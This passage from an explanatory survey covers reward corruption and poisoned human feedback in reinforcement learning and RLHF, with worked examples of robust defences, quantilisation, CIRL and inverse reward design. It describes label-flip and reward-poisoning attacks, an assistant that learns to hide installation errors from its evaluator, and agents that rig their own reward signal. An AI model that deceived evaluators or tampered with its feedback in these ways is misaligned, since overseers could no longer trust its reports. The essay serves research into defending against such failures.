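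The follow-up also fixes a weakness in the first algorithm. That algorithm's error bound divides the corruption term by how often the agent visits its least-visited state and action, so a pair visited once in a thousand steps makes the term a thousand times larger. The new algorithm gathers data in large batches and updates the table once per batch. This removes the factor, and the bound matches the theoretical limit when only rewards are corrupt. The new algorithm also tolerates false reports of which state came next. Both algorithms need an upper bound on η, and the follow-up's trimming rule can't work when η is above about 8%.

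### Planning for the worst plausible reward

In RLHF the agent has to infer the rewards from comparisons before it can plan, so an attack on the labels affects the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, through the fitted reward model. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies the offline case, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try out actions. Each item is a pair of recorded runs with a label for the one a person preferred. An attacker inspects the data and changes the labels, the recorded runs or both in up to a share η of the items. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, but an attacker who inspects the data before choosing which items to change belongs to the stronger model.

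Their general method has three steps.

1. Fit the reward model to the most believable part of the data. The learner starts from a guess, keeps the 1 − η of labels to which that guess gives the highest probability, refits the rewards to those labels and repeats until the fit stops improving.
2. Collect every reward model that explains the data almost as well as the fitted one. The margin for "almost" has a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part proportional to η, which doesn't.
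3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model in that set. The algorithm searches for the model under which even the best policy gains least over a reference policy, and then optimises for that model.

Suppose two reward models survive the second step. A bold policy earns 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second, while a cautious policy earns 0.6 and 0.5. The learner picks the cautious policy because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the bold one. If an attacker planted evidence for the first model to promote the bold policy, the learner has avoided being misled into choosing it. If there was no attacker and the first model is right, the learner has given up 0.3 in reward unnecessarily.

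How fast the error grows with η depends on what the recorded runs cover. The bounds assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which are numbers that describe each state and action.

| What the data cover | Error bound grows roughly as | Reduction in the bound if η falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the features | η, though slightly more slowly | about 40-fold |
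| The average features of a good policy | √η | 10-fold |
| The directions in which a good policy's runs vary | η^(1/4) | about 3-fold |

With full coverage, the first step is enough, because the honest labels determine the rewards in every direction and the learner can optimise for the fitted model. With partial coverage, the attacker can concentrate on directions where the honest data provide little information. In most of these results, the bound has the form g(η) + c/√N for N comparisons, so collecting more data shrinks only the second term.

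These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. The √η bound also includes a factor of H²d^(3/2), where H is the length of a run and d is the number of features. With ten steps, ten features and every other constant set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible total reward unless η is below 0.01%. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations on a large gridworld, an artificial world of square tiles, and left tests on language models to later work.

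Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several agents, each with its own preferences. They measure error by how much the agents could gain by changing their policies one at a time. This error again grows almost linearly in η with full coverage and as √η with less, multiplied by the number of agents. They note that the third step is difficult because the planner has to consider every reward model in the set, but the assumption that the data cover good behaviour holds only for the true one.

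### Removing the labels that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the labels that would do the most harm if they were wrong, whereas label filters such as RIME and R3M look for labels that seem wrong. The paper assumes an attacker who can flip up to K of N labels to steer the model towards a policy the attacker has chosen. The learner knows K, or an upper bound on it, and nothing else about the attack.

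The method relies on a property of DPO that holds when the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in its features, apart from a normalising constant. Let v be the difference between the two answers' features, and let p be the probability the model currently gives to the correct order. A correct label pushes the model along v with strength β(1 − p), and a flipped label pushes it the opposite way with strength βp. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by β, whatever p is. The possible harm from a flip is β times the length of v, which the learner can calculate for every pair before training and without knowing which labels are false.

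Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest harm scores and trains on the rest. The error in the training gradient then has two parts:

attacked and trimmed − clean and complete = (clean and trimmed − clean and complete) + (attacked and trimmed − clean and trimmed)

The first bracket is the bias the defence introduces by discarding data that may have been good. The second is the part of the attack that the defence does not remove. It is at most Ks/(N − K), where s is the highest score among the remaining pairs.

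Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.2, and an attacker can flip 100 pairs. Against plain DPO, the attacker can shift the gradient by up to 100 × 2/10,000 = 0.02. Trimming the high-scoring pairs lowers this to 0.002, but it also introduces bias, for which the general bound is 0.022. The total guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for plain DPO. The same would happen with other numbers, because the bound on the bias includes the summed scores of the removed pairs divided by N, which is already the worst an attacker can do to plain DPO. Trimming helps if the removed pairs would have taught the model roughly what the remaining ones do, but this isn't guaranteed. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

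The test of the defence, Trim-K, used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. That share is described as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. Results were measured as divergence from a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. That attack suits the defence unusually well, since it targets the pairs that the defence removes. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen policy, the lowest divergence was 0.118, from combining trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The same penalty without trimming gave 0.130, so adding trimming reduced the divergence by only 9%.

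K is hard to choose because the guarantee no longer applies if it is too low, and the learner discards clean data if it is too high. A softer version gives high-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them, which keeps more of the data but lets more of the attack through. At attack shares below 20%, the defences could introduce bias that does more harm than the attack. Attackers may well operate in that range, since users in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments changed a language model's behaviour with only hundreds of examples.

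### When an attack can't succeed cheaply

Some problems resist poisoning even if the learner takes no precautions. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out which ones in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, again for worlds with linear rewards and transitions. Their attacker sees each reward, may change it before it reaches the learner, and wants the learner to follow a target policy. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the target in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, while the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards grows more slowly than T.

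Their test computes the largest gap g by which false rewards can make the target action better than every alternative wherever the target policy goes. The false rewards must be consistent with the features and leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged. The problem is attackable if and only if this largest g is above zero.

If such rewards exist, the attacker needs to corrupt the reward only when the learner tries something other than the target action. A competent learner soon stops trying the alternatives because they look worse, so the total corruption stays small.

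As an example where no such rewards exist, suppose a learner predicts a reply's reward from a single feature, its length. A short reply has length 0.5 and a true reward of 0.4, and a long one has length 1 and a true reward of 0.8. To make the learner prefer the short reply, the attacker reports a reward of 0 for the long one. But each time the learner gives the short reply, the true reward of 0.4 pushes its estimate for the long reply back towards 0.8, and it tries the long reply again. The attacker has to keep corrupting rewards, and the total corruption grows in proportion to T. If the learner had a separate feature for each reply, the attacker could lower one estimate without affecting the other.

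Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, after training a network to find a linear description of each. The tasks that the test classified as robust were markedly harder to poison. But the result applies to the linear description, and the researchers give no guarantee for the original task.

A successful attack of this kind changes only a vanishing share of all rewards but nearly every reward for the alternatives, so a limit on the overall corrupted share gives little protection. The robust Q-learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming Huber contamination, which affects each reading with the same probability whichever action produced it.

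In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an adversary who can flip a limited number of preference labels. In each episode, the agent receives one comparison between its latest run and a fixed reference run. The adversary sees the honest label and may flip it, up to C times in total. The agent gives less weight to comparisons in directions where it has little data, because one false label there would move its estimate the most. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so flipping that label can't change the weight. Regret over N episodes grows as √N plus a penalty proportional to C. If C is a fixed share of N, the penalty per episode doesn't shrink as N grows.

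Corruption is more damaging when an agent must guard against rare disasters. Ni and Lai measure an agent by its average reward over the worst share α of its runs. When α is 10%, the ordinary term in the regret bound is about three times as large as in a bound for average reward. The penalty for corruption is ten times as large, because an adversary can target the few runs that count.

### Are people really adversaries?

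Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, object that fully adversarial models are "over-pessimistic" about ordinary people. Someone choosing music on a new service may misjudge their own taste at first, but they learn. The paper models this with a dueling bandit, in which an algorithm offers two options each round and sees only which one the person picks. In round t, the person may misjudge the difference in value between the options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the largest possible error in round 10,000 is a tenth of that in round 100, while with ρ = 1 it never shrinks.

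The paper proves that under this restriction, any learner's regret over T rounds must still grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. It also gives an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had found the same rate for arbitrary corruption with the same total. Because that work concerned somewhat different problems, the paper presents the match only as a hint that imperfect people may be no easier to learn from than adversaries.

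The objection still has some force, because people who learn produce less corruption in total, even though a given amount does as much harm either way. With ρ = 0.75, regret per round falls in proportion to T^(−0.25), so it shrinks tenfold between ten thousand rounds and a hundred million. With a constant share of adversarial labels, it would level off. The improvement depends on the assumption that people learn, which fails for the assistant's user who is getting more hooked on a game with every session.

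### Choosing at random among good options

All these guarantees assume a limit on the corruption in the data, either as a share of the observations or as a total. But an agent that chooses where to go can increase that amount itself. The shower may be one place in a thousand, but once the robot from the first section settles there, nearly all its new readings are false. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the number of corrupt states. At most q of the |S| states give a false reward, and an adversary may choose which ones.

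Under that limit, a single corrupt state with the highest observed reward can still make an agent that maximises observed reward lose almost everything. An agent that treats the reward as evidence can do nearly as badly. The adversary succeeds because it can predict which state the agent will choose. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the choice unpredictable. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

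Besides the limit q, the regret bound assumes that the agent can reach every state, that it can stay in any state, and that states with high true reward are common. Specifically, for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states must have a true reward of at least δ. For example, at least half must have a true reward of at least 0.5, and at least a tenth must have a true reward of at least 0.9.

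Let n be the number of states with an observed reward of at least δ. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. So the expected true reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/n)

Because good states are common, n is at least (1 − δ)|S|. (A corrupt state that looks bad doesn't upset this, since the agent never picks it.) Writing x for the corrupt share of states, q/|S|, the expected reward is at least

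δ − xδ/(1 − δ)

A higher threshold δ makes the honest states in the draw better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − δ)² = x, so the best threshold is δ = 1 − √x. With that threshold the expected reward is at least (1 − √x)². Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Corrupt share of states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
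|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For small shares the bound is about 2√(q/|S|), so here too the error falls only with the square root of the corruption.

The agent has to choose randomly among rewarding places rather than among actions. Many reinforcement-learning agents already take random actions some of the time, but if ninety-nine actions out of a hundred lead to the shower, a random action will usually lead there. A quantiliser that knows of two rewarding places, the shower and the kitchen, chooses each half the time, however many actions lead to the shower.

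Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. With one corrupt tile in 25, the best threshold in theory is 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column gives the expected true reward from picking one tile uniformly at random from those above the threshold.

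| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With four goal tiles, the quantiliser at threshold 0.8 earned 0.765 on average, while Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile and earned 0.009. The quantiliser's result in any one run depends on chance, because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays on it for good. The standard deviation between runs was 0.32.

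With one goal tile, the agent earned only 0.049 at the same threshold. This setup violates the assumption that good states are common. At a threshold of 0.8, the proof requires at least 0.2 × 25 = 5 tiles with an observed reward of 0.8 or more. Four goal tiles and the corrupt tile make exactly five. With one goal tile, only two tiles qualify, including the corrupt one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

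That doesn't fully account for the result. An even draw between two tiles should still earn about 0.45. All three thresholds should also give the same reward, because they lie between the empty tiles' 0.1 and the goal tile's 0.9 and so select the same two tiles. But the measured rewards were 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049. The agents in the experiment must have differed from the idealised one in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

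Agents can rarely earn reward by standing still in real tasks. Everitt and colleagues give a general version that chooses among policies that get reward from different states, but say it is unsuitable for practical use. They are more hopeful about cases like the boat race, where going round in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantiliser that gave up that 20% could choose from many winning strategies.

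*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is usually safe even if nobody has inspected the heap. It also raises several objections. Somebody has to supply a heap that is mostly sound, estimate how bad the rotten apples are and decide how much risk to accept. As a designer makes the agent more selective, its performance will improve, perhaps until it suddenly fails. And an agent that quantilises has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself, or to build a successor that does.

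## The case for evidence: inferring the true preference behind the signal

Quantilisation still makes the observed reward the agent's target and only limits how hard the agent pursues it. Other researchers make the true reward the target and let the agent use ratings and choices only to work out what the true reward is. Their main argument, as Everitt and colleagues report it, is that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence, because worse evidence would make it worse at its task.

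Suppose an agent has to give a person either A or B and thinks each is equally likely to be the one they want. It can consult a channel that prints the right option 90% of the time, or it can rewire the channel to print "A" every time. An agent that earns a point for an "A" on the printout expects 0.5 points with the working channel and 1 with the rewired one, so it rewires. An agent that earns a point when the person gets the right option has a reason to protect the channel, because it expects 0.9 points with the working channel and only 0.5 with the rewired one, whose printout is uninformative.

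The argument applies to any agent that maximises expected true reward, such as the CR agent from the first section, as long as it updates by Bayes' rule and knows how its actions affect the evidence. Its current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold after an observation, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a report from the working channel is equally likely to move the probability of A to 90% or 10%, so the average is still 50%. The agent can therefore make its evidence more or less informative, but it can't plan to become more optimistic.

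### A reward function as a clue to what its author meant

Even a handwritten reward function can count as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with those two terrains. If the robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't mention, and takes the function literally, it will drive through the lava.

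Inverse reward design asks what Alice probably wanted, given what she wrote and where she expected the robot to work. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in training:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, measured by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training world, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a stated reward. With β = 2, Alice is about seven times as likely to write a reward function that produces training behaviour worth 1 as one that produces behaviour worth 0. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward, given the stated one.

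Since the training maps have no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on those maps. Alice's choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and the robot keeps its initial beliefs about it.

That uncertainty doesn't protect the robot unless it also plans cautiously. Suppose the robot gains 2 points by taking a shortcut through lava, but thinks there is a 10% chance that lava is harmful and would make it lose 10 points. The expected gain is 2 − (0.1 × 10) = 1 point, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the robot's beliefs and plan for the least favourable ones, much as Mandal and colleagues do to guard against attackers.

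In the hardest tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each tile, and lava covered 5% of the test map. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The task became much harder for every method when Alice's reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it could mistake lava for the target. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The formula also assumes Alice's mistakes are independent, so it doesn't account for systematic errors.

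### A person who is trying to teach

Alice writes her function once and leaves, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person who stays and interacts with the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone act and assuming they act well. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes this a game for two players. Only the human knows θ, the parameters of the reward function, but both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and on both their actions. The robot never sees this reward during the game, so it updates its belief about θ by watching what the human does.

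Because the robot's payoff depends on what it learns, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a robot watches as a person chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such behaviour learns only that θ is below one half, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that they want both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

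Filtering out suboptimal choices as errors would discard the most useful demonstration. A robot that takes the choice as proof that θ is exactly 0.5 would also be wrong, though the mistake does no harm here. The meaning of the choice depends on why the person made it.

The researchers also simulated robots that expected different levels of competence from their teacher. Those that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and those that expected perfection also did badly, because many values of θ lead to the same perfect route. Regret was lowest in between, so allowing for some human error made the demonstrations more informative.

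Solving CIRL takes a lot of computation, and the original model assumed a rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed that assumption. The original model also holds θ fixed, so it cannot represent a user whose preferences the assistant has changed. A robot using it would treat the 5s for the addictive game as evidence of what the user wanted all along.

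### What the evaluator saw and believed

People can also give wrong feedback because they don't know what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure.

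Suppose the user values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden one at −10. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the installation was skipped, so they value the log at −1. Standard RLHF assigns that −1 to whatever the assistant actually did. A hidden failure therefore scores −1 while a visible one scores −5, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

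Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent raises its apparent performance by making the evaluator overestimate it. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by filling the log with detail that the user doesn't want. They prove that if evaluators see only part of what happens, and what they see depends only on the state, a policy that is best by RLHF's standard but not by the true one shows at least one of these faults. (The proof also requires that the truly best policy is not among RLHF's favourites.)

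A learner that knows the user's beliefs can do better by treating the −1 as 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of a skipped installation). If other feedback shows that skipping is worth 0, a hidden failure must be worth −10. Without that feedback, the learner can't rule out that both are worth −1, in which case hiding the error would still be better than showing it.

Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for what remains, which is the set of changes to the return (the total reward of a run) that would leave all the evaluator's answers the same. More comparisons of the same kind can't reduce it. In three of four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose a bad action, a learner with the exact belief model chose the best action. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors because of the ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and the researchers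 attribute that success to luck.

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents beliefs as a short list of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes praised a hand that was only in front of the ball. A learner with a model of their beliefs could attribute the praise to grasping instead. Lang and Forré show that an inexact belief model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity about the person's values. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks but have not tested this.

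Raters also have beliefs about what the agent can do. A short road along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. They also prove, under strict assumptions that include noiseless labels, that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a misjudgement of 0.1 could lower total reward by up to 10.

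### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

All these methods fix the rule for interpreting feedback in advance, and that rule may be wrong. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski starts from that possibility and argues that if no feedback is perfect, people should be able to say how sure they are when they give it. A rater who is 70% sure that A is better would then shift even odds to 7 to 3 in A's favor, whereas an ordinary label doesn't record the rater's doubt.

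Stated doubt doesn't help with systematic bias, since biased raters can be confident. To handle such bias, Demski asks for reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the system can revise as it learns more about the people who gave it. The ten reports from the first section were evidence for A if errors were symmetric, but for B if raters leaned towards longer answers. A learner that first assumed symmetric errors and later discovered the bias could revise its conclusion only if it had kept the reports.

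Demski applies the same demand to the rule for revising, and to the rule for revising that rule, because each could be wrong. People can't give explicit feedback at every level, so lessons from one level have to carry over to the others. A hypothesis would then affect how much the system trusts other hypotheses, and even itself. In the comments on the essay, Demski concedes that how all this should work "seems quite unclear".

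### What a model of the corruption buys

Simple cases need no such machinery. Return to a person who wants either A or B with equal probability. With probability 0.1, the channel is stuck and reports "A" whatever the person wants. Otherwise each report is independently right with probability 0.9. After n reports, all for A, the odds on A are

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ)

The 0.1 in each line is the stuck channel, which produces the same reports in both cases.

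| Reports, all for A | Odds on A | Probability that the channel is stuck | Odds on A if the agent ignores sticking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 1 | 18% | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.6 to 1 | 21% | 81 to 1 |
| 10 | 4.1 to 1 | 39% | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 30 | 1.4 to 1 | 84% | about 4 × 10²⁸ to 1 |

Agreement between reports is at first evidence that they are correct. After the second report, further agreement starts to suggest that the channel is broken, because a working channel would sooner or later make a mistake. If a working channel is right 90% of the time, the probability of ten correct reports in a row is 35%, and the probability of thirty is 4%. An agent that treats the reports as independent grows more confident with each one, though after thirty its confidence should be almost back to its starting level.

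A single report for B shows that the channel isn't stuck, which makes the reports for A far more credible. With nine reports for A and one for B, the odds on A are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

An attacker who controls the channel and wants the agent to choose A could exploit this by sending nine reports for A and one for B. The model would trust these forged reports because it allows for faults but not for deliberate deception. To guard against this, the agent could assume a 1% chance that an attacker is imitating a working channel for someone who wants A, taking that 1% from the 90% assigned to a working channel. The odds on A could then never exceed 0.9/0.01, or 90 to 1, however many reports arrived.

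These figures also depend heavily on the assumed chance of sticking. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten reports for A would give odds of about 36 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The agent can't tell from the ten reports which chance is right, so it needs another source, such as the channel's repair history.

### Near-maximal regret in an easy world

Everitt and colleagues prove that using rewards as evidence can fail completely without such a source. This can happen even in easy worlds that meet the conditions for the quantilisation bound and have as few as two states that give false rewards. In some classes of these worlds, the CR agent's regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

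The proof goes roughly as follows, with ten states as an example.

1. The agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two states are corrupt.
2. The agent visits every state and sees each of the ten rewards once. It can learn nothing more, because a second visit shows the same number.
3. Its beliefs now make one state look best. Say it is the one with an observed reward of 1. The agent goes there and stays.
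4. In another world of the same class, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the state that showed 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two are corrupt.
5. Both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent makes the same choice in both. In the second world it earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1.

With a hundred states, the regret is 0.99 per step, even though 98 of the states show their true reward. Different starting beliefs don't help much. An agent that distrusts high readings might prefer the state that shows 0.7, but in some other world in the class, that state is the worst. The theorem requires only that the agent prefers a single state after some set of observations, which is true for almost any starting beliefs.

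An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence has no motive to inflate it, but it can still mistake an inflated reward for an accurate one and settle in a state where the reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents "are not fail-safe solutions to the reward corruption problem".

However, the theorem is about the worst world in a class, but the CR agent maximises its average over the worlds it considers possible. If accidents gave two of a hundred states random readings, the highest reading would usually be genuine and the agent would usually do well. The result is much more worrying when an attacker picks the states, or when a fault, like the one in the shower, always produces a high reading and so attracts the agent.

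### A person misread in one room

CIRL agents learn from what people do instead of from a reward signal, and some researchers thought this would protect them. Everitt and colleagues built a counterexample. In terms of a house robot, there are two rooms. The robot can go to either, or it can wait and let the person's gesture influence where they end up. Its camera fails in room 2, where every gesture looks like "room 2". The robot considers two explanations:

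- The person prefers room 1 and the camera in room 2 is faulty. They are really gesturing for room 1, which gets them there half the time.
- The person prefers room 2 and the camera works. They are gesturing to stay, which fails half the time.

Under either explanation, the robot sees a gesture for room 2 and then ends up in room 1 half the time. Watching from room 1 doesn't help, because the person's gesture there has no effect on what happens next and so reveals no preference. If the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the camera works rather than being faulty, the odds are the same after a thousand gestures. So it takes the person to room 2 and stays there. If the camera is faulty, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

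The robot behaves like the one in the shower, even though it didn't break the camera and gains nothing from the fault. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is more contrived than the shower example, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners. They also warn that a very capable CIRL agent might find states in which all the evidence points to a very high reward.

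They propose richer data as a remedy. If the robot could ask about room 2 while standing in room 1, the evidence would no longer all come through the faulty camera, and they prove that with enough uncorrupted viewpoints the CR agent's regret per step falls to zero. People also learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect inverse reward design to work best when the robot can ask the designer follow-up questions.

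### How errors in the human model spread

The other remedy is to model more accurately how people err. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner given the correct model of each bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, the standard model in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they can't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

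A wrong model can even reverse the conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are mistaken about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the cheap ones have sold out. A robot that assumes the cheap ones were in stock will infer that the shopper likes to pay more. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available choice for the worst one and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Some mistakes about the options do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure could err in the safer direction.

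These are large errors, but a small error in the model can also lead to a very wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a squared error in the reward of more than half the largest possible value. Suppose a learner watches someone steer and records twenty wheel angles. The person's true habits could differ from the model only in tiny intervals around those twenty angles. The difference would be negligible overall, but it would affect all of the learner's data.

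An accident is unlikely to put the errors exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues prove a much better result for behaviour that responds smoothly to the reward, in the sense that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as some reward rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

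(2/c) × D

where D is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, and c measures how strongly curved the function is. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving that to 0.1 requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The condition is not universal, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it.

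In simulations with short-sighted people and people who overestimated their control, small modelling errors led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-optimal policy to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. This is encouraging, but each model in the series was a step directly towards the correct one, and researchers improving a real model of human behaviour wouldn't know which direction that was.

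Lang and colleagues give a similar guarantee for models of what evaluators believe. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be very large when the feedback barely distinguishes two sets of values.

Both guarantees assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right. That assumption fails for the robot with the faulty camera. One of its two explanations is exactly correct, but it can't tell which, so a more accurate model of the person wouldn't help. It needs evidence that doesn't pass through the camera in room 2.

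## The case for separating feedback from the action it judges

A designer can set up training so that no action affects its own evaluation, instead of modelling how feedback goes wrong. An agent trained this way doesn't have to work out which ratings are accurate. It may still corrupt its feedback by accident, but training won't reinforce the action that caused this.

### Goals the agent can't choose

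An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to steer what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if that is its goal, or 1 point for becoming a doctor if that is its goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable, because the reward function the agent expects to learn depends on what it does. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the right answer is a fact about the world and asking only reveals it.

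A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks the mother, because it would earn 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. In a simulated version, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking either. Until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it pursued the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

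The remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but its message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The same counterfactual approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. But designers have to settle the process in advance, because one that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable.

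In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot also can't influence its goal, because θ is fixed, but it can still get θ wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a model of a sensible user may not fit feedback the agent has tampered with.

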